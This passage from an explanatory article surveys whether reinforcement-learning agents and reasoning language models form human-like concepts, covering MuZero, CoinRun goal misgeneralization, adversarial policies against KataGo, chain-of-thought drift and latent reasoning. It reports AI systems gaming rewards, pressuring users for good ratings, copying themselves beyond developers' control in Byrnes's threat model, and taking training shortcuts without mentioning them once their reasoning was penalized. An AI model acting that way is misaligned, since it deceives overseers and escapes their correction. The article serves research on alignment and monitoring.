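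The DQN's features only partly matched brain activity. In Enduro, a feature that responded to cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors of brain activity in every player, while one that responded to the score display was among the worst in five of the six. The sky in the game changes with the weather and time of day, which makes no difference to how people steer. Activity in parietal areas was largely unaffected by these changes, but most of the DQN's features still carried information about them.

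*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) compared how well three agents predicted the brain activity of 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro. Average scores in Breakout were 70 for the people, 43 for a basic DQN, 470 for the stronger Ape-X and 768 for SEED, which also has a memory of earlier moments. SEED predicted brain activity best, especially in parietal areas and those that prepare movements. Ape-X predicted it hardly better than the basic DQN, although it scored more than ten times as many points in Breakout.

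Playing better was therefore not enough to make an agent's representations more like a person's. SEED's memory may explain its advantage, but Haberland and colleagues note that SEED also had more units and far more training. They cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning agents predicted players' brain activity better than systems trained to imitate human play. If that holds more widely, an agent does not need human examples to develop human-like representations.

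Predicting brain activity from an agent's features has the same limits as probing, and Haberland and colleagues warn that it doesn't show a shared mechanism. The method also gives little weight to features that don't help the prediction, so an agent with 50 brain-like features and 450 unfamiliar ones could still score well.

People playing these games may also use intuitive theories that the agents lack. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) scanned people's brains as they learned Atari-style games and compared the activity with a model that learns an intuitive theory of each game and plans with it. They found signs of such theories in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and these signs briefly grew stronger when the model revised its theory. Researchers designed the model to learn theories, so the experiment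 is evidence about how people learn, not about what an agent would develop on its own.

Haberland and colleagues' results fit this difference. Their agents' activations matched the players' brain activity less closely in part of the prefrontal cortex than in other areas, though the researchers suggest the games may demand little of that region. The players had practised each game for 35 minutes, or roughly 95,000 frames, before the scan. The basic DQN trained on about 60 million frames and still scored lower than the players in Breakout and Space Invaders.

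## How an agent can succeed without the human concept

Training favors learning a human concept only when the concept helps the agent earn reward, and a cruder representation often works just as well. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, is a clear example because its designers specified exactly what its world model has to predict.

### What MuZero's model has to predict

Because MuZero starts without the rules of the game, its network also has to predict the consequences of each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that do this:

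s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far into an internal state, s⁰. The function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The function f takes any internal state and produces a policy and a value. The tree search runs entirely on these internal states and never predicts a board or a screen.

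During training, the network predicts five steps ahead along a sequence of actions that the agent really took. The loss, which training tries to make small, is:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The last term penalizes large weights θ. The reward target is the reward the agent received. As in AlphaZero, the policy target comes from the search and the value target is the result of the game. In Atari games, the value target is instead the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. Nothing in the loss requires the internal state to match the real position or to contain enough information to reconstruct it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning accurate.

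MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain when such a model is good enough. David Silver is a co-author of both this paper and the MuZero paper. The principle starts from the standard way to update the value of a state s under a policy π:

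(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action the policy chooses, S′ is the next state, γ is the discount and v is any function that gives each state a number. The update is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A learned model produces its own version of the update, written T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if:

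T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is in a corridor outside two rooms that differ only in the colour of their doors. Each room is worth 10 points, and driving forward earns 2 points and always leads to the room with the red door. With a discount of 0.9, the true update is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. A model that assigns each room a probability of ½ gives 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 10), which is also 11. The model is wrong about where the robot will end up, but the mistake doesn't affect the value.

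MuZero learns its own internal states, so it can use one state for two rooms with different coloured doors if the rewards, values and best actions are the same in both. No probe could then read the colour of the door from that state.

Suppose someone starts leaving toys in the red room, and its value falls to 4 points. The true update becomes 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, while the model that confuses the rooms gives 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3. The colour is now useful, and a model without it is no longer value equivalent.

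Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models. If every policy and every function is included, only the true model remains. This fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents with many goals. An agent with a single goal has much less need to model its environment accurately.

The principle allows an agent to discard the colour of the door but does not require it to. Grimm and colleagues also proved that the true model is always value equivalent, so a robot that remembered the colour of every door would satisfy the condition too. In practice, networks often keep information they do not need, as the DQN did with the changing sky in Enduro.

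A network benefits more from dropping such details when its capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state, and restricted the size of both. Planning with the value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the restrictions were tight.

The principle describes MuZero only approximately. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extends it from single updates to whole value functions and connects it to a simplified version of MuZero's loss. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that minimising MuZero's value loss does not generally give the correct update, even if the model's transition probabilities are exactly right. MuZero's training therefore does not guarantee that its model keeps everything that matters for value.

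### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

A model that keeps only what its training requires may fail when the agent considers unusual actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 agents trained on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The study compared the total reward each learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total.

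The predictions were accurate over one or two steps but got worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's own behaviour. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training badly misjudged the better policies the same agents learned later. An agent with such a model might reject a good plan because it had never tried anything similar.

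MuZero's search normally avoids much of this problem because the learned policy directs it towards familiar actions. He and colleagues removed that guidance and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that success depended mainly on the model. The search failed completely at the spacecraft task and Breakout. It had some success at balancing the pole, but did much worse than the same search with a perfect model.

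Schrittwieser and colleagues reported better results in Go, where MuZero's search did as well as AlphaZero's search with the real rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. But they still used the policy to guide the search, so it may have stayed mostly on lines that the model predicts well.

To see what MuZero's internal states contain, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained it together with a decoder, a second network that turns an internal state back into a picture of the game. In Go and Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row, the decoded boards were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after 20. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't recover the ball even from the current state, although the agent played about as well as one trained without a decoder.

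The agent may have represented the ball in Breakout even if the decoder left it out, because the ball covers only a few pixels and a decoder can reproduce most of the screen without it. A probe trained to find the ball's position would be a better test. Training with the decoder also favored keeping visual details, so an ordinary MuZero agent might keep fewer of them.

The difference from human thinking is clearer in Gomoku. A person stops considering moves once someone has won, but MuZero's search can continue past the end of the game. In one decoded search tree, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the value estimate still favoured Black. In general, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves after a win, even though the network had not learned that a win ends the game.

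Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero can tolerate an inaccurate model partly because its search averages many value estimates. If one estimate is 0.3 too high and another 0.2 too low, their average is only 0.05 too high. This tolerance has limits, since performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell when the search grew to thousands of simulations per move.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also appear to follow a human concept when it has only learned something that coincides with that concept. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, the game in which Hilton and colleagues found readable features. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward.

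The trained agent avoided obstacles and reliably reached the coin, so it appeared to be seeking the coin. When Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random locations, the agent usually ran past it and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

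This was an actor-critic agent, so it had learned both a policy and a value function. Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's output on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

In a further test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end. The value function gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the policy kept moving the agent right, through the wall, all 114 times the agent reached it. So the value function had learned roughly "be at the wall" and the policy "go right". Neither had learned "get the coin", although all three goals produced the same behaviour in training.

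The network may still have been able to detect coins. The agent that Hilton and colleagues studied had features that responded to coins, and this network could have a similar feature that doesn't control where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so the coin probably had some influence on its behaviour. But the agent lacked a goal that depended on the coin, and a probe that found "coin" in its activations would not have revealed this.

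In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze by rewarding it for reaching a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it then chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The reward in training had given it no reason to prefer colour over shape, or shape over colour. A person might have made the same choice, so the test shows how the agent generalised, not that it made a mistake.

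Varying the coin's position during training largely solves the CoinRun problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at finding it away from the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These results also refine Hilton and colleagues' hypothesis about varied training, because they suggest that the kind of variation matters. CoinRun's original levels already varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end.

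Varying the reward's position worked less well in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

*CoinRun* (2023) tried a different fix, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Its agent trained with the coin always on the right and learned to seek the coin when it appeared elsewhere. The agent kept learning on the test levels, though without reward information. The original test was harder because it allowed no further training on the new levels.

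### Rings of stones in Go

The CoinRun agent was no better than a competent human player, but a similar gap appeared in Go programs far stronger than any person. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. Much of the game is judging which groups are safe.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

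The researchers' first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. This adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search, and 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

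The adversary was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs. For most of each game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. Often the estimate fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of their games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. They even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. Other people have used the strategy against several other Go programs.

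The problem was KataGo's judgement of which groups were safe, not its world model, since it had the exact rules of Go. Its judgements matched the human concept in ordinary games but failed for groups that formed rings. A probe trained on ordinary games might therefore have found a representation of "this group is safe" that appeared accurate.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding positions with rings to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

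Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later networks and tried two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. Each repaired program then examined 65,536 positions per move in games against a newly trained adversary.

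| Repair | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries won by capturing rings. The repairs made attacks harder, and the program from the nine rounds of training was especially good at beating adversaries it had already met. But slight changes to the ring's size or the stones inside it caused new mistakes, even though a human player would find the versions about equally easy. *Beyond the Board* reports similar results for KataGo's December 2023 network, which lost 65 per cent of games to a new adversary when it searched 4,096 positions per move and 27 per cent when it searched 65,536.

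Another adversary exploited a weakness that did not involve rings. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 per cent of games when the network searched 512 positions per move.

KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network might judge groups with a local rule that fails on large shapes. For example, if information passes from stone to stone, the network might count the same escape route twice when the stones form a ring. The vision transformer also fails, which makes this explanation less likely. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that self-play is the cause, because two copies of a program share the same misjudgement and so neither learns to exploit it.

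KataGo's network seems to distinguish rings from other shapes but evaluate their safety incorrectly. Wang and colleagues compared positions with a ring to nearly identical ones without, and found that a few channels in layer 26 of the network responded very differently. Training on positions with rings changed the same channels. Tseng and colleagues may therefore go too far when they say that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)".

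These tests include no KataGo network newer than May 2024, so they don't show whether the versions people use in 2026 have the same weakness.

### Byrnes's argument about value functions

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a similar gap could make the agents Silver and Sutton propose dangerous. Steven Byrnes is a safety researcher who studies reinforcement learning agents that plan. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but not that they know how to control its goals. Part of his argument can be set out in four steps:

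1. An agent cannot receive the reward for a plan before carrying it out, so it uses a learned value function to judge possible plans.
2. Training makes the value function match the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones.
3. An agent that invents new plans will keep considering new situations.
4. The reward can correct a mistake after the agent has acted, but for some plans that is too late. An agent might, for instance, copy itself beyond its developers' control or change its own reward function.

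Byrnes illustrates the difference between value and reward with people who avoid an addictive drug. The drug would feel good, which corresponds to reward, but they expect to regret becoming addicted and so place a low value on taking it. Some people with alcoholism take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward function. These choices make sense to the person, but a programmer who had written the reward function would struggle to predict what the agent would end up wanting.

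MuZero and KataGo both support the first step, since their searches use a learned value function to evaluate positions. The CoinRun agent does not support it, because its value function helped to train the policy but did not choose the actions. The policy chose them, and the agent walked past the place that the value function rated highest.

Good evidence supports the second step. The CoinRun agent's value function did not respond to the coin, and KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win games it was about to lose. MuZero's value estimates became less accurate as its actions became less familiar.

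Planning can make such errors worse. If an agent correctly values a hundred familiar plans at 10 points or less, but values one strange plan at 12 when it is worth nothing, it will choose the strange plan. An agent's own search can therefore find errors in its value function, much as the adversary found KataGo's errors.

The evidence for the third step is mixed. MuZero succeeds partly by keeping its search close to familiar behaviour, and when He and colleagues removed this restriction, it mostly played badly. KataGo's mistakes also made it lose rather than skilfully pursue some other goal. The CoinRun agent stayed competent while pursuing the wrong goal, but it had no explicit search, and there is no evidence that it invented plans. The agent that Byrnes fears would have to predict unfamiliar situations well while misjudging their value, and none of these agents clearly did both.

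These experiments do not test the fourth step. The agents could not copy themselves or change their rewards, and researchers could always restart the game. The experiments also do not address Byrnes's claim that such agents would be indifferent to human welfare unless their rewards included something like human social instincts.

### Correcting rewards from feedback

Silver and Sutton had already proposed in their chapter that a neural network could calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user were unhappy, their feedback would change how the network combined signals such as heart rate and sleep, so that it could "identify and correct any misalignment". Silver said in a podcast that an agent asked to make paperclips could similarly adapt if it detected it was causing people distress, though he added that he did not claim to have the answers.

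Byrnes objects that feedback is one more signal an agent could manipulate. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker might attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for user satisfaction might pressure the user into giving good ratings. He also argues that adjusting the mix of signals won't help if every possible mix rewards some harmful behaviour. He accepts that developers can fix most problems in today's agents by changing the reward or the training and trying again, but he worries about agents capable enough to foresee such corrections and plan around them.

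In CoinRun, feedback that changed the reward function would have had no error to correct, because the agent already earned points only for reaching the coin. The agent needed training levels in which going right did not always lead to the coin.

Continual learning, which Silver and Sutton also propose, might provide such experience. If the agent had kept learning from reward after the coin moved, each level in which it missed the coin would have been evidence against always going right. Langosco and colleagues stopped training before their tests, so their results give little evidence of how quickly an agent would recover.

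The attempts to fix KataGo are a less encouraging precedent. Its developer had the correct result of every game and could add as many examples of the mistake as he liked, but the network learned to handle the rings of stones it had seen and then lost to slightly different ones.

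## Language models that reason in words and in vectors

Nobody trained MuZero to keep the internal states it plans with readable. Language models that write a chain of thought seem like the opposite, because they learned from human text and write their intermediate steps in sentences, but developers now often train them with rewards that don't depend on those sentences.

### Why the reward ignores the wording

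For mathematics and programming, a common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, or RLVR. The model reads a question x, writes a chain of thought z and gives an answer y. A program then checks the answer and awards 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If y* is the right answer, the model's expected reward on the question is:

R(x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y* | x, z), summed over every possible chain z

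The wording of a chain affects this total only through the second factor, the probability of the right answer once the model has written that chain.

Suppose a model is asked the total cost of three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $2 each. One attempt reads "Three notebooks cost $12 and two pens cost $4, so the total is $16." Another reads "12 pen dog 4 so 16". Both earn 1 point. If the model finds the right answer slightly more often after chains like the second, training will favour them.

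Training can also spread odd wording by accident. In one common version of the method, the model makes dozens of attempts at each question, and training raises the probability of every word in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If a successful attempt contained "dog", then "dog" becomes a little more likely in that place, whether or not it helped. The effects on useless words should roughly cancel out over many attempts, but the reward doesn't remove harmless ones.

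The chain of thought stays in English mainly because the model starts from pretraining, which made ordinary sentences likely. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

### Chains of thought that people cannot follow

Language drift, a model's movement away from ordinary human usage, is older than today's chatbots. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2018 experiment in which simple agents invented a code of abstract symbols from scratch because they had to communicate to reach their goals. In another experiment, from 2020, language models that played communication games with each other changed the meanings of existing words.

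The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions, and reported in 2025 that its reasoning had "poor readability and language mixing", with switches between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but lowered the model's performance. The mixing is weaker evidence of unfamiliar reasoning than it may seem because, as Sullivan and Koller point out, bilingual people also switch languages in mid-sentence, and a reader who knows both languages can follow them.

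Some chains are unreadable in any language. METR, which evaluates AI models, found a passage containing the words "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, shortly before the model turned to its final code. Jose found in 2025 that leading models sometimes produce unreadable passages inside otherwise valid chains, and that removing them considerably harms performance.

Jose's result is good evidence that the strange text helps the model, but it is less clear how. The words might have acquired a private meaning, or the extra positions alone might help, since each additional word gives the network another round of computation. Replacing a strange passage with meaningless filler of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

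### A definition of drift and three theorems

Sullivan and Koller define drift as a distance between the model and an idealised distribution P, which gives the probability that people would write each chain and answer:

LD(π) = E[ Σ P(z, y | x) × ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

The sum is over all chains and answers, and the average is over questions people ask. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows when the model gives a low probability to things people write.

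Their first theorem states that RLVR permits unlimited drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the chain people are least likely to write and then gives the right answer. Increasing this model's share in a mixture with the original never lowers the reward, but it pushes the probability of every normal chain towards zero, so drift grows without limit.

The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate complete examples of questions, chains and answers. Drift has a finite upper limit in this case, because a model that stopped writing chains like the examples would match them less well. That limit may still be large. Also, if the examples were hard to read, the model would learn to write that way and still stay within the limit.

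According to the third theorem, which is the most worrying, whatever limit a developer places on drift, some higher limit would allow a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller infer that developers may be unable to keep chains of thought readable in frontier models without giving up performance.

The proof relies on a perfect model, which is certain of the right answer and so gives zero probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes give. This makes its drift infinite. Any model within the drift limit could gain reward by becoming slightly more like the perfect one, so the best model within the limit can improve only by exceeding that limit.

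### Why being right counts as drift

This proof does not involve unreadable text because of how drift is defined. Drift over chains and answers together is the drift in the answers plus the average drift in the chains that accompany each answer. A model's answers can drift a great deal even if the chains that accompany each answer do not drift at all.

Take a question that people answer correctly 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a model answers it correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and always writes what a person who reached the same answer would have written. Its chains add nothing to the total, which is:

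0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.999) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ −0.23 + 6.12 ≈ 5.9 nats

| Model's chance of a right answer | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 99% | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 5.9 |
| 99.9999% | 12.1 |

The figure rises without limit as the model becomes more confident, even though every sentence it writes is plain English. A model that wrote like a person half the time and produced the same line of gibberish the other half would score only about 0.7 nats, because it would still give each human chain half its normal probability. The definition therefore wrongly ranks the second model as more readable than the first.

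Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in their third theorem can be entirely in the answers, but maintain that this "still undeniably constitutes language drift". They argue that most human reasoning chains on a hard question lead to wrong answers, so if a model kept writing those chains but followed them with right answers, its words could no longer mean what people mean by them.

The argument leaves out the possibility that the model can write the chains that the successful 10 per cent write, nearly every time. Even when nobody has solved a problem, a correct chain may be unlikely only because it is new. Novelty does not by itself make a chain illegible, since mathematicians regularly read new proofs.

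The third theorem therefore proves that a model cannot maximise its reward while still making people's mistakes. It does not prove that readable reasoning lowers performance. DeepSeek's language penalty provides better evidence that it does, though only from one kind of penalty on one model. Sullivan and Koller report no experiment on the third theorem and do not determine how much drift a practical level of performance requires.

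This objection doesn't apply to the first theorem, because its proof uses chains that people would almost never write. But the theorem describes what the reward allows, and training may never produce such chains.

### Small models before and after training

To test whether training produces drift, Sullivan and Koller trained three small language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They trained each model five times by RLVR and five times by supervised fine-tuning.

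They could not calculate drift directly, so they measured how easily other models could follow the chains. They cut each chain off at ten points, hid the question and asked three small chatbots to guess the answer the chain was leading to. A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer from the model that wrote the chain, even if that answer was wrong. In the table, a negative legibility score means the chains from RLVR were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning.

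| Model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The pattern was similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with nearly equal accuracy. They attribute the pattern to how much each model had to learn. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems but often failed to stop after its answer, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of solving problems, and according to Sullivan and Koller, this changed their language as a side effect.

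The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a single contrasting model, Qwen, which differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy. Familiarity may also have affected the scores. Fine-tuning taught the models to imitate GSM8K's own solutions, and the three chatbots may have been trained on text in that style.

The drift was mild. One question asked for the price of a $100 visit to a dog groomer after a 30 per cent discount. After RLVR, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" and then correctly answered $70. A person can follow this easily, but "cost of the dog" has started to mean the cost of the grooming. The meaning of "tired" could shift in the same way in the health assistant.

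In a further test, models from separate training runs had to interpret each other's chains. Llama and Gemma models trained by RLVR were worse at this than the fine-tuned models were, so each run seems to have changed the chains in a different way. If this also happens in larger models, a developer could not rely on a model from another run to interpret a model's chains.

### What a readable chain can leave out

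A chain of thought written in perfect English can still omit what matters most. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner, which earns a point for each gram of dust it collects, learns that it can tip its dust onto the floor and collect it again. If it wrote a chain of thought, the trick would appear as something like "empty the bin, then clean up". A designer might penalise every chain that mentions the trick. The robot could then avoid the penalty by giving up the trick or by using it without mentioning it.

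Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A reader who counted only the mentions would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

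Such a penalty may not always have this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that reinforcement learning made chains of thought less informative in some earlier experiments but not in others.

Chains of thought can also be incomplete without any penalty, a problem that Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already examined. A model may reach an answer early and then write steps that don't affect it. It may also calculate in its activations while it writes, so that almost any words would work equally well.

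To check whether their small models settled on answers early, Sullivan and Koller cut the chain of thought short and measured how likely each model was to give the same answer. For nearly all the models, this probability rose as they kept more of the chain. To check for hidden calculation, they replaced the chain with one of similar length from another question, which made the original answer less likely for every model. The models were therefore using the reasoning they had written.

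Neither check can establish that a chain is complete. The robot might depend on every sentence it writes about its route and still leave out the trick with the bin. To find an omission, researchers need to know from a source other than the text what influenced the behaviour, as Google did with the shortcuts.

### Passing vectors instead of words

Latent reasoning does away with the text. Normally, a language model turns its final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary, selects one word and reads that word back in. The selection discards information. If "30" scores slightly higher than "40", the model writes "30", and the next step receives no direct record that "40" came close. A latent reasoning model skips the selection and feeds the activations themselves back in:

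hₜ = F(question, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here F is the network, hₜ is its list of final activations at step t, and eₜ₊₁ is the vector it reads at the next step. After a fixed number of steps, the model returns to words and writes its answer.

Coconut and CODI are two widely studied designs. In Coconut, g leaves the activations unchanged, while in CODI it is a small extra network. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) explain how both learn from written solutions in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* Coconut starts as an ordinary model that writes its steps, and training replaces those steps with vectors one at a time until no written steps remain. CODI trains two versions together, one that writes its steps and one that does not, and makes their activations match at a key point.

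Supporters of latent reasoning hope it will make models reason better as well as faster. If language is a poor medium for thought, as some argue, then having to choose words limits reasoning, and vectors might allow a model to reason better. One proposal is that a single vector can hold several partial solutions at once, so that the model searches many paths in parallel.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Coconut and CODI on arithmetic and on logic puzzles about categories, using two small base models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Llama with a billion parameters. On arithmetic with Llama, written reasoning was correct on 59.4 per cent of questions, CODI on 56.0, Coconut on 35.7 and answering immediately on 30.1. CODI processed or wrote about 13 items per question, compared with 30 for written reasoning.

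Both latent models beat written reasoning on the harder logic puzzles. This seemed to support the idea of parallel search, but the advantage probably came from the training, and the latent steps added little or nothing. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the models before their first latent step, the answers were almost always the same. They then trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps or after latent steps. With the training data equal, immediate answers scored within half a percentage point of latent reasoning on the logic puzzles.

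### Reading arithmetic in the vectors

On arithmetic, by contrast, the models did need at least some of their latent steps, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined what those steps contained. They used vocabulary projection, which takes a vector the model never turned into a word and scores words against it in the way the model normally does to choose its next word. Suppose a latent vector is (2, 1), and the model's vectors for "30", "40" and "dog" are (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives scores of 2.5, 2 and −2, so "30" ranks first.

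In one question, a woman solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut, the highest-scoring entries at three of the latent positions were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

To check thousands of such cases, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that looked for a complete expected solution among the ten highest-scoring entries at each position. It accepted several valid solutions per question and could take starting numbers from the question itself. Depending on the model, the program found a complete solution for 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers and 24 to 36 per cent of wrong ones. When it searched instead for solutions to five unrelated questions, it found at least one in 2 to 8 per cent of cases.

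The last figure is an important control because vocabulary projection always returns words and numbers, even for a vector with no human meaning. Finding some familiar numbers would therefore prove little. Three of the four models stored mainly the results of steps. Without the numbers from the question, the program found complete solutions for only 8 to 17 per cent of their correct answers.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then tried to recover solutions without knowing them in advance. They guessed a step, such as 10 × 3 = 30, changed one number in the question and checked whether the vector changed as predicted. If the woman solves four crosswords, the 30 should become 40. They tested each step with three such changes. For Coconut on GPT-2, all three had the predicted effect at every step in 67 per cent of correct answers, and at least one did at every step in 93 per cent. Coconut's share was up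 to 49 percentage points lower on the larger Llama model.

These models seem to keep human content in vectors that nobody can read directly. But their training made this likely, since Coconut was trained by replacing written steps with vectors, and CODI was trained to match a model that wrote its steps out. Neither model developed its latent steps through open-ended reinforcement learning, the case most relevant to Silver and Sutton's prediction. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the readable solutions may result from how these models were trained, and that vocabulary projection may fail on models less closely tied to language.

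### The same patterns without latent reasoning

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also describe their evidence as correlational. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) addressed this weakness in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* by looking for the same patterns in models that lacked the proposed mechanism. Their most useful comparison model, pause-as-thought, was trained in the same stages as Coconut, but at each latent position it received a fixed learned vector instead of its own previous activations. It therefore could not pass information from one latent position to the next in the same way.

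Pause-as-thought showed the same apparent search through the logic puzzles as Coconut. On arithmetic, its positions yielded correct intermediate numbers more often than CODI's, although it answered fewer questions correctly. Finding correct intermediate numbers at a latent position is therefore not enough to show that a model is reasoning by feeding vectors back to itself.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent steps from models that had learned to use them. The figures show the percentage of correct answers.

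| Model | Logic, with steps | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with steps | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with shuffled training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On logic, three of the four models lost almost none of their ability, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe. On arithmetic, the ordinary Coconut lost most of its ability, but the version with shuffled training stages improved. Whether Coconut's latent steps are essential or harmful can thus depend on the version.

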